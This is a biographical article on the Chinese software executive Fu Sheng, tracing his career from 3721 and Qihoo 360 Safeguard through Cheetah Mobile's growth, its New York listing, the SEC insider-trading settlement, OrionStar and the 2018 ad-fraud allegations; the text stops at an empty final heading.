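# Fu Sheng: a professional biography, from Qihoo 360 to Cheetah Mobile and OrionStar

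## 2003 to 2008: 3721, 360 Safeguard and the break with Qihoo

Fu Sheng (傅盛; "Sheng Fu" in company filings) is a Chinese software entrepreneur and the chairman and chief executive of Cheetah Mobile, a software and robotics company listed in New York. His career has followed most of the shifts in Chinese consumer software since 2003, from browser add-ons and free security programs to phone apps for foreign markets, service robots and artificial intelligence. In 虎嗅网's interview *傅盛谈AI时代* (2026), he calls himself a product manager who has kept his curiosity and admits that he has not had a hit in the past ten years.

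Fu earned a bachelor's degree in economics from the Shandong Institute of Business and Technology in 1999. The earliest job listed for him on Cheetah Mobile's *Management Team* page is product manager of two programs, Internet Real Name and Internet Assistant, from March 2003 to October 2005. Both programs belonged to 3721, a company Zhou Hongyi (周鸿祎) had founded in 1998. Zhou was Fu's boss for most of the next five years and has been his opponent on and off since then.

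### 3721 and rogue software

Internet Real Name was a browser add-on that let Chinese users reach a company's website by typing its Chinese name into the address bar, provided the company had paid 3721 to register the name. Without it, users had to remember website addresses in Latin letters, and search engines were still new. 滕 and 杨 (2012), in *奇虎 360*, a case study from the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, put downloads at over a million by January 2000, when China had only 8 million internet users. 3721 announced in October 2001 that it was making money, ahead of every other Chinese internet company.

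3721 then faced competing address tools from the China Internet Network Information Center, which manages the country's domain names, and from the search company Baidu, which charged businesses nothing for lookups. Such a tool had value only while it was installed on users' computers, so the companies fought over installations. 3721 partnered with small websites that promoted its add-ons in pop-up windows, some of which users could not close. It also bundled the add-ons with free programs. The installer offered a choice, but anyone who clicked through without reading got the add-on as well. 3721 used technical tricks to block its removal, and an ordinary user could hardly get rid of all of it. At the worst point, the rival address tools were blocking and deleting one another on users' computers.

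Programs that install themselves by stealth or bundling and resist removal are known in Chinese as 流氓软件, or "rogue software". In July 2005 an internet industry association published a list of ten such programs, with 3721's Internet Assistant in first place. Fu was its product manager at the time. The case study does not link him to the way 3721 distributed its add-ons, and Zhou no longer owned the firm, which Yahoo had bought for $120 million in January 2004. But Fu had worked on Internet Assistant for more than two years before he moved to a program for removing it, and he presumably knew how such software embedded itself in a computer.

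### 360 Safeguard, from July 2006

Zhou left Yahoo's China business in July 2005. Qi Xiangdong (齐向东), who had been general manager of 3721, left in August. In September he founded Qihoo, which supplied search technology to online forums. Fu joined in November. Zhou and three venture capital firms put $20 million into Qihoo in March 2006, and Zhou became its chairman that August.

Forum search did badly, but a side project saved the company. It was a tool for removing rogue software, which Zhou gave to a small team inside Qihoo after he had invested. People called Zhou "the father of rogue software", and he told Teng and Yang that his bad reputation would follow him whatever he did next unless he built a remover. The tool also had no competitors. Established antivirus companies thought the work was technically beneath them, doubted that anyone would pay for it and did not want to make enemies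 of the firms whose programs they would be deleting. The industry association had asked companies to restrain themselves, with little effect.

Qihoo released 360 Safeguard (360安全卫士) in July 2006. It was free, and the first version only removed rogue software. By one count, at least 130 such programs were then in circulation. Qihoo later added other functions that users liked, such as clearing junk files, and by June 2007 the program reached 28.11% of its potential audience each month.

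In the same month Qihoo added the removal of trojans, malicious programs that pass for harmless ones and can steal the passwords to a user's accounts. The original market, removing rogue software, was shrinking by then, as some makers of rogue software gave up and others moved into viruses and trojans. Qihoo now competed with the antivirus companies for the first time, but Zhou thought they were poorly equipped to deal with trojans. He reasoned that a person could learn to write a trojan in a few days, so variants multiplied and each hit only a small group of people, while a typical antivirus company released one version a year and updated it a few times. After Qihoo added trojan removal, Safeguard had about 100 million users.

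陶 (2013), who interviewed Zhou for the newspaper *China Trade News*, lists Windows security patches and faster start-up among the later additions. In the interview, Zhou advised starting in areas that large companies overlook, which fits Safeguard's first year well.

Qihoo decided which programs its removal tool treated as rogue, and it did not always decide fairly. In December 2010, more than two years after Fu had left, a Beijing court ordered two 360 companies to pay Baidu 385,000 yuan in a case reported by the lawyers Ning and Shan. According to China IP News' *Baidu Defeats 360 in Unfair* (2013), the 360 website had labelled Baidu's toolbar malicious and misled users into deleting it.

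### How a free program earned money

Safeguard brought in no licence fees, which antivirus companies depended on. Rising (瑞星), the market leader, charged 80 yuan a year for its 2008 edition. Qihoo at first used Safeguard to promote an antivirus program from the Russian company Kaspersky, offering it free for the first six months and then selling subscriptions. Zhou later wanted to make antivirus software permanently free, but Kaspersky refused and the partnership ended.

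Qihoo found a lasting source of revenue in a web browser. It released 360 Safe Browser in May 2008, with help from an outside studio that had five or six years' experience of building browsers, and marketed it to people who worried about banking and shopping online. These people already trusted Safeguard and had it on their computers. By default, the browser opened on a start page that Qihoo controlled, a directory of popular websites with a search box. Google paid Qihoo for searches made through the box, and those payments made up 21% of Qihoo's revenue in 2010. Advertisers bought the best positions on the page, and shopping and games sites gave Qihoo a share of what they earned from its visitors.

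Giving security software away was therefore a cheap way to build an audience. Rivals like Rising could match the price only by giving up their main source of income.

Fu left three months after the browser came out, before most of this money arrived. Qihoo made its first profit in 2009, on revenue of $32.3 million. By 2011 revenue had reached $167.85 million, 73.3% of it from online advertising. But Fu had seen the model take shape, and he used it again at Cheetah Mobile. TechNode counts the company among a handful in China that adopted the model, steering users of free software to a browser and earning from search, advertising and games.

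### What Fu himself did

Sources differ on Fu's job title at Qihoo. Cheetah Mobile's investor page lists only "various management roles" from November 2005 to August 2008 in the department that developed the 360 products. Cheetah Mobile's *Executives* page and the World Economic Forum's *Fu Sheng* profile both list him as general manager of the software division. The Forum's profile adds that he held the post for five years and led the development of Safeguard.

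He cannot have been at Qihoo for five years. By the company's own dates he was there for less than three, and Qihoo was not yet three years old when he left. Five years roughly fits the whole period from March 2003, so the profile has probably combined his jobs at 3721, Yahoo and Qihoo. The title is better supported, because it also appears in Marbridge Daily, a newsletter that had no reason to flatter him. Its *Qihoo 360 Sues Kingsoft Network Technology CEO* (2011) refers readers to its item of 19 August 2008, headed "Qihoo 360 GM Resigns".

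The accounts differ more seriously on who made Safeguard. 滕 and 杨 never mention Fu. They write that Zhou sees the need, forms the team, studies the competition and decides to go after trojans, and much of their evidence is Zhou's own recollection. 唐辰同学 (2026) tells a very different story in *「鸿膝当碎」，傅盛咽不下对周鸿祎的「怨气」*, an opinion column that draws on Fu's statements over the years. In this version, Zhou is focused on beating Baidu at search and nobody is looking after Safeguard. Fu takes it over with two or three people, and they combine add-on removal, security patches and one-click cleaning in a program that a complete beginner can use. This is why admirers have called him the "father of 360 Safeguard".

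These accounts can be reconciled. Zhou may well have ordered the tool for the sake of his reputation and then left it alone while he worked on search, and the project may have existed for a while before Fu took charge and made it succeed. Fu claims less credit than his admirers give him. He has said that Zhou deserves the most credit for what 360 became, and that he never disputed this. Most likely, Zhou supplied the idea of attacking rogue software, along with money and authority, while Fu ran the product day to day as it grew. It is unclear who thought of which feature.

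Fu should not get credit for 360 Antivirus, the program that broke the market for paid antivirus software, which people often confuse with Safeguard. Qihoo released a first version in July 2008, about a month before he left. Fu's department may have worked on it, but it flopped, with only about 1% of Chinese internet users at the end of the year. Zhou concluded that it was too big and too heavy. Qihoo cut the interface down to three buttons and stopped the pop-up warnings that interrupted games and presentations. It also moved the lists of known good and bad files from the user's computer to its own servers, which made scans faster and spared users the constant updates. The permanently free version 1.0 came out in October 2009, fourteen months after Fu's departure. It reached 29.3% of users by December and 63.5% by January 2011, by which time Rising was down to 10.4%. Safeguard had built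 the audience for it.

### The quarrel and the lawsuit

Fu's account of the break, as 唐辰同学 relays it, begins in April 2008, when Zhou asked him to work out how to distribute shares among the 360 staff without saying how large the pool was. Fu proposed giving the security team 2% of the company, the same as the search team. Zhou was furious and told Fu he could not use his team to bargain. Fu says he wept on the spot and later understood Zhou to have meant that he should "first acknowledge imperial power", and only then talk about cooperation.

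The proposal was less presumptuous than Zhou's reaction suggests. Search was failing, Safeguard was becoming the company's main asset, and the people who had built it wanted equal treatment. The columnist thinks Safeguard's importance was the problem, because someone who makes the product a whole company depends on becomes a risk to the man in charge. That is a guess about Zhou's motives, and the account of the scene comes only from Fu.

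Zhou's side of the quarrel is less well documented. Li Zhao (李钊), a former chief architect at Qihoo, published a hostile account of Fu's departure, claiming that Fu had made destroying 360 his goal in life. Relations between Fu and Zhou certainly got worse once they were competitors. By Fu's account, Zhou tried to talk the investor Lei Jun (雷军) out of backing Fu's next company. When the internet group Tencent invested in Fu's business in 2011, Zhou wrote online that Tencent now kept a dog.

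The terms on which Fu left became the basis of a lawsuit. He held 200,000 Qihoo shares under the staff stock plan. To keep them, according to Marbridge Daily, he agreed not to join a direct competitor or disparage the company for eighteen months, and Qihoo could take the shares back if he broke the agreement. The column 唐辰同学 describes stricter terms, including a ban on hiring Qihoo's staff and a permanent ban on disparagement. It also reports that Fu believed Qi Xiangdong, who had told him that the agreement was a formality and that staying out of security software for six months would be enough.

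On 29 September 2011 Qihoo sued Fu in the High Court of Hong Kong. By then he was running Kingsoft Network, a security company that had absorbed Conew, the firm he had led since September 2009. Qihoo alleged that Fu and Conew had used its trade secrets to develop a free antivirus program resembling its own, and that he had recruited its former employees. According to TechNode, Qihoo also alleged that he had competed within the restricted period and criticised Qihoo in public. Qihoo announced that it had already bought back his shares, then worth about $3.42 million, for 1 yuan. It asked the court to certify the purchase and to order Fu to dismiss eight former Qihoo employees, including his chief technology officer, Xu Ming.

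The dates seem to count against Fu on the non-compete term. It ran for eighteen months, from August 2008 to February 2010, and he became head of Conew five months before it ended. His best defence would have been that Conew was not yet a competitor, since its early name, Conew Image, points to its photo-editing software. The claim would then depend on when Conew began work on antivirus software. A resemblance between the two companies' antivirus programs does not prove the separate claim that Conew used Qihoo's secrets.

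No ruling in the case has come to light, nor any formal reply or counterclaim by Fu, although the Hong Kong court files may contain them. Fifteen years later, the two men appeared to have reconciled. In January 2024 Zhou attended one of Fu's product launches and talked with him on stage for over an hour. DoNews' *周鸿祎* page reports Zhou saying that Fu had made great progress and that the past no longer mattered. But in October 2026, after Zhou broke his knee while climbing, a screenshot of a gloating post under Fu's name spread on the Chinese internet. 快科技's *360创始人周鸿祎攀岩摔成粉碎性骨折 傅盛深夜疑发朋友圈：苍天有眼* (2026) treats the post as unverified, and Fu had not commented.

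In March 2026 Fu wrote in several group chats that Zhou had once promised to return at least 100 million yuan to him if he would stop the Hong Kong case, that he had agreed, and that Zhou stopped answering once 360 had listed its shares in mainland China. It is odd that Fu would have had a case to stop, since Qihoo was the plaintiff. He may have been pursuing his own claim over the shares, which would fit the word "return", although the sum is more than four times what they were worth when Qihoo sued. 360 replied the same day that it was preserving evidence and would take legal action over rumours and false information. Four days later Fu apologised, writing that he had been drinking and had lost his temper when Zhou rejected his late-night calls and deleted him as a contact. In the passages that 唐辰同学 quotes, he neither repeats nor withdraws the claim about the money.

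## 2008 to 2015: Conew, Kingsoft Network and Cheetah Mobile's New York listing

In November 2008, three months after leaving Qihoo, Fu became a vice president of Matrix Partners China, a venture capital firm. In September 2009 he moved to Conew (可牛, also written Keniu), a young Beijing software company, as chairman and chief executive. These dates come from Kingsoft Internet Software Holdings' *Draft Registration Statement* (2014), an early prospectus for the company now called Cheetah Mobile. Matrix backed Conew, and its founding managing partner, David Ying Zhang, later sat on Cheetah Mobile's board.

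### Conew and its buyer

Conew made a photo editor called Keniu Image and a free antivirus program. It launched its security service in May 2010, three months after Fu's non-compete agreement with Qihoo expired. The date supports Fu's side in Qihoo's lawsuit, although the programming must have started some time before the launch.

Five months later, Conew found a buyer in Kingsoft (金山), a Hong Kong-listed company. Kingsoft made the WPS office programs, online games and a Windows antivirus program, Duba (毒霸), which dated from November 2000. Qihoo had been giving away antivirus software since October 2009, and Kingsoft needed to respond. According to TechNode, observers saw the purchase as a move against Qihoo.

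Kingsoft wanted Conew's people, who knew Qihoo's way of doing business better than almost any other team. Conew's programs can hardly have been the attraction, since its security service was five months old and the subsidiary that ran it went dormant as soon as the sale closed. Xu Ming, Conew's chief technology officer, had been a director of technology at 360 Safeguard from 2005 to 2007, and before that an engineer at 3721 and Yahoo. Xiao Jie, who became a vice president at the time of the purchase, had been a public relations director at Qihoo.

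### The merger of November 2010

Kingsoft (2010) announced on 10 November that its security business and Conew were combining as Kingsoft Network, with Fu as chief executive. Wang Xin, who had run Kingsoft's security business, became chief operating officer, and Xu became chief technology officer. This put the start-up's managers in charge of a much older and better-known business. Kingsoft's chairman, Pak Kwan Kau, said Kingsoft brought technology and a good brand, while Conew's team had experience of running internet products. Kingsoft knew how to write antivirus software and sell it as a package, and Fu had helped build a security program that made money in other ways.

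Kingsoft bought all of Conew through a Cayman Islands subsidiary it had set up in July 2009. Fu, Xu and Matrix became shareholders in that subsidiary, but Kingsoft kept control. Later investors mostly bought preferred shares, so the division of ordinary shares roughly reflects the original split. At the end of 2013 Kingsoft held about 72% of the ordinary shares, excluding a block held in trust for staff. A holding company belonging to Fu and Xu held 18%, and Matrix held 8%.

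Neither Fu nor Chen Rui (陈睿), who went on to run the video site Bilibili, was the sole founder of Cheetah Mobile, though some profiles say Chen was. Kingsoft created the legal company, and the business came from Kingsoft's security division and Conew. The 2014 draft prospectus does not list Chen among the directors and executives. Profiles may credit him because Beike Internet, a security start-up associated with him, joined the group in January 2011. When Fu talks of founding Cheetah Mobile in 2010, he means the merged business.

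On the day of the merger, Fu announced that the simplified Chinese personal edition of Kingsoft Internet Security would be free. He knew this model from Qihoo, and Kingsoft Network copied the rest of it too, sending users to a start page, Duba.com, and releasing a browser called Cheetah (猎豹) in June 2012. The change hurt the company at first, and it lost 30.2 million yuan in 2011. Security software and related services still brought in 116.1 million of that year's 140.1 million yuan in revenue. Kingsoft had agreed to lend the company up to 110 million yuan, but it never drew on the loan. In 2012 advertising revenue grew almost ninefold, to 212.4 million yuan, and the company made a small profit.

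### From Chinese PCs to Android phones abroad

Giving Duba away kept Kingsoft Network in the market, but Qihoo still dominated security software and browsers on Chinese PCs. In an interview, *Cheetah Mobile Grew Fast Because of Our Globalization Strategy* (Neelima, 2015), Fu recalled concluding in about 2012 that a small company could not compete in China with Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Qihoo and the phone maker Xiaomi. Hardly any Chinese internet company was seeking users abroad, so he looked there.

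The company already had one phone app, Battery Doctor, released in July 2011. In September 2012 it released Clean Master for Android, which deleted junk files, freed memory and removed private data. Cleaning had been one of Safeguard's most popular functions on the PC, and Clean Master brought it to phones. Fu told Neelima that the company concentrated on this one small app because demand for such tools was already proven in China and companies elsewhere had not noticed.

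According to Kingsoft's *Annual Report 2013*, the app's monthly active users rose from 13 million in June 2013 to 84 million in December. By March 2014 there were 139.9 million. These counts are generous, because the company included any device that had the app installed and went online at least once in the month, whether or not the owner opened the app.

In a speech at the RISE conference in Hong Kong in July 2015, Fu described how he won these users. Before app stores, he said, a company going abroad had to rent an office, hire staff and sign up local partners before it had any customers, whereas Google Play let it find users first. By his account, Cheetah Mobile had 50 million monthly users in the United States and Europe before it opened an office in either. A team of more than 30 people in Beijing answered reviews in over 20 languages, starting with the one-star ones, and passed complaints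 to the developers to fix. Clean Master's average rating was 4.7 out of 5. The company also signed agreements with more than 70 phone makers and network operators, and Samsung built Clean Master's software into its Galaxy S6.

He gave less attention to the cost. Advertising firms told TechNode that the company had spent heavily on acquiring users abroad since Clean Master came out, and its accounts support this. Selling and marketing expenses rose from 57.2 million yuan in 2012 to 201.5 million in 2013 and 580.6 million in 2014, when they made up a third of revenue. Good reviews and word of mouth surely helped, but a large part of Cheetah Mobile's growth came from this spending.

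### What the free programs earned

Revenue grew more than twelvefold between 2011 and 2014, as the accounts in Cheetah Mobile's *Form 20-F*, its annual report for 2014, show.

| Million yuan | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 140.1 | 287.9 | 749.9 | 1,763.6 |
| Online advertising | 23.9 | 212.4 | 612.6 | 1,322.6 |
| Games and similar services | 0 | 2.4 | 83.2 | 400.7 |
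| Security software and other | 116.1 | 73.1 | 54.2 | 40.3 |
| Mobile share of revenue | – | 2.2% | 7.4% | 26.4% |
| Net profit or loss | –30.2 | 9.8 | 62.0 | 67.9 |

In 2013, the last full year before the listing, advertising made up 81.7% of revenue. As at Qihoo, much of this was payment for traffic. Shopping sites and search engines paid for the visitors who reached them through Duba.com and the Cheetah browser. Games accounted for 11% of revenue, and security software and other services for the remaining 7%, though TechNode attributes all the non-advertising revenue to games. Alibaba supplied 25% of the company's total revenue, Baidu 19% and Tencent 14%.

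The three big customers provided 58% of revenue, and they had other reasons to pay besides the visitors they received. Tencent had been feuding with Qihoo since 2010, and Baidu was losing searches to Qihoo. Tencent, also a shareholder, paid Fu's company 7.0 million yuan in 2011, the year it invested, and 69.8 million in 2012. Cheetah Mobile did deliver the visitors these companies paid for, but some of its income probably depended on their quarrel with Qihoo, and Fu could not control how long that would last.

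Almost none of the company's revenue came from Clean Master. Its phone apps together earned 55.3 million yuan in 2013, about a quarter of what the company spent on selling and marketing. The company did not start earning significant revenue from users abroad until the second quarter of 2014, and in the meantime revenue from Chinese PC users funded the expansion. Investors had asked Fu how he would make money abroad. "Frankly, at that time I didn't know," he later told Neelima. He reasoned that it had to be possible because Google and Facebook made their money outside China.

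### The New York listing

The January 2014 draft prospectus still used the name Kingsoft Internet Software Holdings. That spring the company renamed itself Cheetah Mobile, after its browser. The new name suited a company that wanted to attract investors with its mobile business. But in its *Free Writing Prospectus* (2014), a supplement dated 5 May, Cheetah Mobile warned that many businesses in China and the United States used the word "Cheetah" and that one of them might sue over the trademark.

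Cheetah Mobile began trading on the New York Stock Exchange on 8 May 2014. It raised $168 million by selling 12.0 million American depositary shares at $14 each. Each depositary share represented ten ordinary shares. Renaissance Capital's *Cheetah Mobile prices IPO at $14, within the range* (2014) put the company's fully diluted value at $2.1 billion. Kingsoft, Xiaomi and Baidu privately bought more shares at the same time, for about $50 million based on the prospectus figures. Burroughs (2014), in *VC-backed Cheetah Mobile posts modest gain after $168m IPO*, reported an opening price of $15.25 and a close of $14.26 on the second day.

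In its first-quarter results, Cheetah Mobile (2014) reported 362.0 million monthly active users for March 2014. Of these, 222.5 million were on phones and tablets, nearly five times as many as a year earlier, and 63% of the mobile users were outside China. Mobile brought in only 17% of the quarter's revenue, so people who bought the shares for the growth abroad were buying what was still mainly a Chinese PC advertising business.

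The new shareholders had little say in how Fu ran the company. Their Class A shares carried one vote each, while the existing owners' Class B shares carried ten. At the end of 2014, Class B made up about 80% of the shares and 97.5% of the votes. The number of Class B shares almost matched what the four main owners had held before the listing, so they had evidently sold very few shares. If so, the votes divided roughly as follows.

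| Shareholder | Stake at end of 2013 | Estimated votes at end of 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Kingsoft | 58.9% | 57% |
| Tencent | 19.6% | 19% |
| Fu and Xu's holding company | 14.7% | 14% |
| Matrix Partners China | 6.8% | 7% |
| Public investors, staff and others | – | 3% |

TechNode gives Tencent 18%, probably because it included the shares in trust for staff.

Fu owned 81.25% of the holding company, which gave him a personal interest of about 12% in Cheetah Mobile before the listing, and he controlled the votes of all the holding company's shares. He also voted some of the staff's shares until the listing. Kingsoft had enough votes to pass any ordinary resolution without him, and its co-founder Lei Jun chaired Cheetah Mobile's board. The draft prospectus set out a plan for Cheetah Mobile to leave game development to Kingsoft, and for Kingsoft to leave security software and browsers to Cheetah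 Mobile.

### Growth in 2014 and 2015, and how Fu explained it

Mobile revenue grew quickly after the listing. Cheetah Mobile (2015) reported that it rose more than eightfold in 2014, to 465.0 million yuan. By the fourth quarter, 24% of all revenue and 63% of mobile revenue came from foreign markets. But operating profit for the year fell from 92.2 million to 82.7 million yuan, as marketing costs nearly tripled and the cost of paying staff in shares more than quadrupled. Investors did not seem to mind, and by the end of July 2015 the ADSs stood at $27 to $28, almost double the offer price.

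That month Fu put the company's monthly phone users at 500 million, 70% of them outside China, and compared this with 40 million two years earlier. The growth was real, but the starting figure excludes the company's existing PC users. Duba alone had 135.2 million in November 2013.

Fu gave much the same reasons for the growth in the interview and the speech. Phone users everywhere now used the same few app stores. Chinese companies gave software away because people in China would not pay for it, and he found that rivals abroad still charged. Chinese developers had learned to make apps easy to use because they had faced years of fierce competition at home and many of their customers had never used a PC. He found American competition mild by comparison. As further evidence, he cited Musical.ly, a ten-person Shanghai start-up backed by Cheetah Mobile, whose music app had just reached first place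 in the American App Store.

This explains well why people installed Clean Master, but it leaves out the marketing budget and the Chinese PC business that paid for it. Fu told the Hong Kong audience that he had put all the company's resources into the global market. He could afford to do so only because Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were paying for visitors from Duba.com. The annual report for 2014 also mentions user complaints about privacy settings and about the promotion of other companies' websites inside the apps.

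As revenue from abroad grew, the company came to rely on Facebook and Google as well. Fu was proud that Cheetah Mobile had become the biggest partner of Facebook's Audience Network, which places Facebook's advertisements in other companies' apps. Google also supplied advertisements, and most of the apps gained their users through its store. Fu regarded these arrangements as a first stage. He bought MobPartner, a French mobile advertising firm, for $50 million, hired more than 40 people from Yahoo's Beijing research centre to work on user data, and aimed to make Cheetah Mobile one of the world's three largest mobile advertising platforms within three to five years.

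To reach the top three, Cheetah Mobile would have to compete for advertisers with Facebook and Google, which supplied its advertisements. Google also ran the app store. Fu chose to cooperate with both companies where they were strong and look for newer areas, such as video advertising. But a cleaning app gave him little to bargain with. Facebook could find other apps to carry its advertisements, whereas Cheetah Mobile had no comparable way to reach Android users outside China if it lost access to Google's services, as it later did.

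## 2016 to 2022: the decline of the app business and the founding of OrionStar

Cheetah Mobile's reliance on a few advertising partners began to hurt the company within weeks of Fu's Hong Kong speech. In August 2015 the largest partner told Fu and Xu Ming, by then president as well as chief technology officer, that it was changing how it calculated payments for advertisements in the company's apps. By the partner's estimate, the new formula would have cut Cheetah Mobile's earnings over the previous two months from $26.1 million to $13.3 million. *In the Matter of Sheng Fu and Ming Xu* (2022), an order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives these figures and describes the partner only as an advertising division of a major social media platform. The partner was almost certainly Facebook's Audience Network.

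The partner wanted better advertising placements. It delayed the full change until the end of August and gave Cheetah Mobile a larger share of the fees for September, but refused to extend that arrangement. Cheetah Mobile tried to improve its placements but had too little success. Its revenue from the partner fell from $52.1 million in the third quarter of 2015, nearly a third of the company's total, to $32.7 million in the first quarter of 2016.

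Cleaning apps were probably always a weak place to advertise, because people open them for a quick job and have little time to notice an advertisement. The phone's lock screen offered many more chances, but some of Cheetah Mobile's foreign partners stopped placing advertisements there in May 2017 and January 2018. By 2019 the company was also losing mobile users in the United States, Europe and China.

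Fu filled the gap with entertainment, mainly the live-streaming service LiveMe and simple phone games such as Piano Tiles 2. Cheetah Mobile's annual report for 2019 shows that entertainment revenue grew more than sixfold in four years, while revenue from cleaning, security and other utility products fell.

| Million yuan | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 3,773.9 | 4,564.7 | 4,974.8 | 4,981.7 | 3,587.7 |
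| Utility products | 3,465.2 | 3,871.0 | 3,439.6 | 3,119.5 | 1,573.0 |
| Mobile entertainment | 281.7 | 693.2 | 1,496.4 | 1,778.9 | 1,871.5 |
| AI and others | 27.0 | 0.5 | 38.8 | 83.4 | 143.1 |
| Operating profit or loss | 216.9 | –12.4 | 446.9 | 467.2 | –1,110.9 |
| Net profit or loss for shareholders | 176.3 | –80.5 | 1,348.2 | 1,166.9 | –314.0 |

Revenue peaked in 2018 and profit in 2017, but the profits of those two years made the business look healthier than it was. Operations earned 914 million yuan over the two years, while income from outside the ordinary business came to 1.79 billion. Utility revenue fell by 19% between 2016 and 2018, although a change in how the company accounted for value-added tax explains part of the drop.

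### The share sales of 2016

On 16 March 2016 Cheetah Mobile forecast a quarter-on-quarter fall in revenue for the first time. Fu told investors on a conference call that the main cause was seasonal. He mentioned lower sales through one of the company's largest advertising partners, but he left out the new payment formula and said he saw no structural change in the market. In the annual report he signed in April, the company said it knew of no trend likely to do serious harm to revenue. The SEC found his explanation misleading because he knew about the formula and the decline it caused was persistent.

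On 29 March, less than two weeks after the call, Fu and Xu set up a plan to sell some of their shares. They set it up through FaX Vision, a British Virgin Islands company owned two-thirds by Fu and one-third by Xu. Under this kind of plan, called a 10b5-1 plan after the SEC rule that allows it, an executive gives a broker trading instructions in advance. The plan can protect the executive against a charge of insider trading, but only if he has no important undisclosed information when he sets it up. Fu and Xu had been receiving regular updates on the partner's payments.

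FaX Vision sold 96,000 American depositary shares (ADSs) before 19 May, when Cheetah Mobile issued a weak forecast for the second quarter and said it would miss its targets for the year. The ADS price fell that day from $14 to $11.43. By selling early, Fu avoided a loss of $203,290 and Xu avoided one of $100,127.

The case took more than six years to settle. On 21 September 2022 the SEC (2022) announced that it had charged both men with insider trading and that they had agreed to pay civil penalties. Fu's was $556,580 and that of Xu, who had left the company in June 2018, was $200,254. Neither admitted nor denied the findings. Each penalty was twice the loss the man had avoided, with another $150,000 added to Fu's, presumably for the misleading statements, which the SEC attributed only to him.

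Fu also accepted restrictions on his trading for five years, until September 2027. He must email the SEC within 48 hours of any trade in Cheetah Mobile's securities, and he must wait at least 120 days after adopting a new trading plan before making the first sale under it. For trades outside a plan, he needs approval from the company's legal department, even though he runs the company. The order did not bar him from serving as an officer or director. It covered his statements to investors and the timing of his share sales, and made no finding about the advertising-fraud allegations of 2018.

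### OrionStar and Kingsoft's votes

Fu founded OrionStar (猎户星空) in September 2016, four months after Cheetah Mobile gave up its targets for the year. OrionStar developed speech and image recognition and the service robots that used them. The timing suggests that he wanted a business that was not subject to terms set by Facebook and Google. OrionStar was outside Cheetah Mobile and Fu controlled it himself, so the listed company had to buy any stake it wanted.

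That purchase also gave Fu control of Cheetah Mobile. In February 2017 Kingsoft, the majority owner, agreed to let him vote up to 399.4 million of its shares in the company. The transfer of votes depended on the approval of Kingsoft's shareholders and on Fu signing an agreement for Cheetah Mobile to invest in OrionStar. It took effect on 1 October 2017 and gave Fu about 38% of all the votes in Cheetah Mobile. Kingsoft could take the votes back if he invested in a competing business or failed to do his best to keep the core managers.

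In March 2018 Fu became chairman, the post Lei Jun had held at the time of the listing. Two years later he had 47.0% of the votes with only 7.0% of the shares. Kingsoft still owned 48.4% of the company but had kept only 26.4% of the votes. Tencent had 22.2% of the votes, so together it and Kingsoft could narrowly outvote Fu.

Fu was now on both sides of every deal between the two companies. If Cheetah Mobile overpaid for OrionStar's shares or robots, he bore about 7% of the cost as a shareholder, but he presumably owned a much larger part of OrionStar, which received the money.

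Cheetah Mobile took about 30% of OrionStar in 2017, with a two-year right to buy more at the same valuation. In 2018 it used part of that right, paying 203.2 million yuan to raise its stake to 41.5%. It used the rest in 2019 for 262.1 million yuan, but its stake fell to 38.7% because OrionStar also raised money from an outside investor in that round. Cheetah Mobile became the exclusive worldwide distributor of OrionStar's robots in November 2018, and it also paid OrionStar for development work. Its payments to OrionStar in 2019 totaled about 377 million yuan, including the share purchase, 98.2 million for products and 16.9 million for technical services.

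Cheetah Mobile's other shareholders had some protection. The fixed valuation would have benefited them if OrionStar's value rose, and the outside investment suggested that someone without Fu's interests thought the company worth backing. Independent directors had made up a majority of Cheetah Mobile's board since March 2018, and its audit committee had to approve related-party transactions. But that committee had two members, one fewer than the New York Stock Exchange normally requires, because Cheetah Mobile used an exemption for foreign companies.

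Cheetah Mobile also lent OrionStar 100 million yuan. In January 2024, the month after it took control of the company, Cheetah Mobile (2024) announced that it had used its conversion right under the loan.

### The advertising-fraud allegations of November 2018

On 26 November 2018, when Cheetah Mobile still depended on its phone apps, BuzzFeed News published an accusation that the company had built a fraud into seven of them, including Clean Master. The evidence came from Kochava, a firm that traces which advertisements lead people to install apps and whose customers included Cheetah Mobile. A year earlier, an investment firm betting against Cheetah Mobile's shares had accused the company of fraudulent business practices, and Cheetah Mobile had denied it.

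App developers commonly pay between 50 cents and $3 to whoever brings them a new user. When the user first opens the app, it checks where the last click on an advertisement for it came from, and that source gets the fee. Kochava found that Cheetah Mobile's apps detected when a user downloaded another app, looked for a fee on offer, and sent a false click that gave Cheetah Mobile the credit. Cheetah Mobile's apps were also programmed to open the new app without the user's knowledge, because the fee was due only once the app had been opened. This practice, known as click injection, takes money from developers and from whoever really brought in the user.

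Kochava recorded videos of the apps running and traced the false clicks to a software kit that Kochava said Cheetah Mobile had developed. BuzzFeed News also reported an analysis by Praneet Sharma of the ad-fraud investigation firm Method Media Intelligence, but the finding it reported from him concerned a keyboard app made by Kika Tech, in which Cheetah Mobile had invested. The evidence against Cheetah Mobile's own apps therefore came mainly from Kochava.

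Cheetah Mobile first suggested that the clicks came from advertising networks' kits, which developers build into their apps, and said it had no control over the kits. When BuzzFeed News relayed Kochava's finding about the kit, the company replied that none of its own kits was involved. It told The Next Web that it planned to take legal action against Kochava, and that other companies' kits generated most of its advertising revenue. Android Authority (2018) put the share from Cheetah Mobile's own kit at 3%.

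The company later objected, according to Adgully's *Cheetah Mobile slams Kochava’s claims of its apps engaging in ad fraud*, that Kochava had run its tests on a simulated phone, and that the false clicks appeared in Kochava's evidence whether or not Cheetah Mobile's apps were installed. This was a strong defence if true, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's first reply, because kits inside the apps could not produce clicks on a phone without those apps.

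Google removed one of the seven apps in December 2018 and left the others in its store. Facebook suspended its advertising dealings with Cheetah Mobile the same month, saying some of the apps broke its policies. Cheetah Mobile could still resell Facebook's advertising through a subsidiary. Shareholders had already sued in New York on 30 November, alleging that the company had misled them about its business since April 2015. Cheetah Mobile said the case had no merit and asked the court to dismiss it. The court had not ruled on that request when the company published its annual report for 2019.

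That report attributes a 49.6% fall in utility revenue in 2019, from 3,119.5 million to 1,573.0 million yuan, to the allegations. They surely did great damage, partly through Facebook's suspension, but the report overstates their effect, because this revenue was already falling before Kochava published anything. The 2019 operating loss of 1.11 billion yuan also included a write-down of 545.7 million yuan on businesses Cheetah Mobile had bought, which the company made because its market value was below its net assets.

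### Google's removal of the apps

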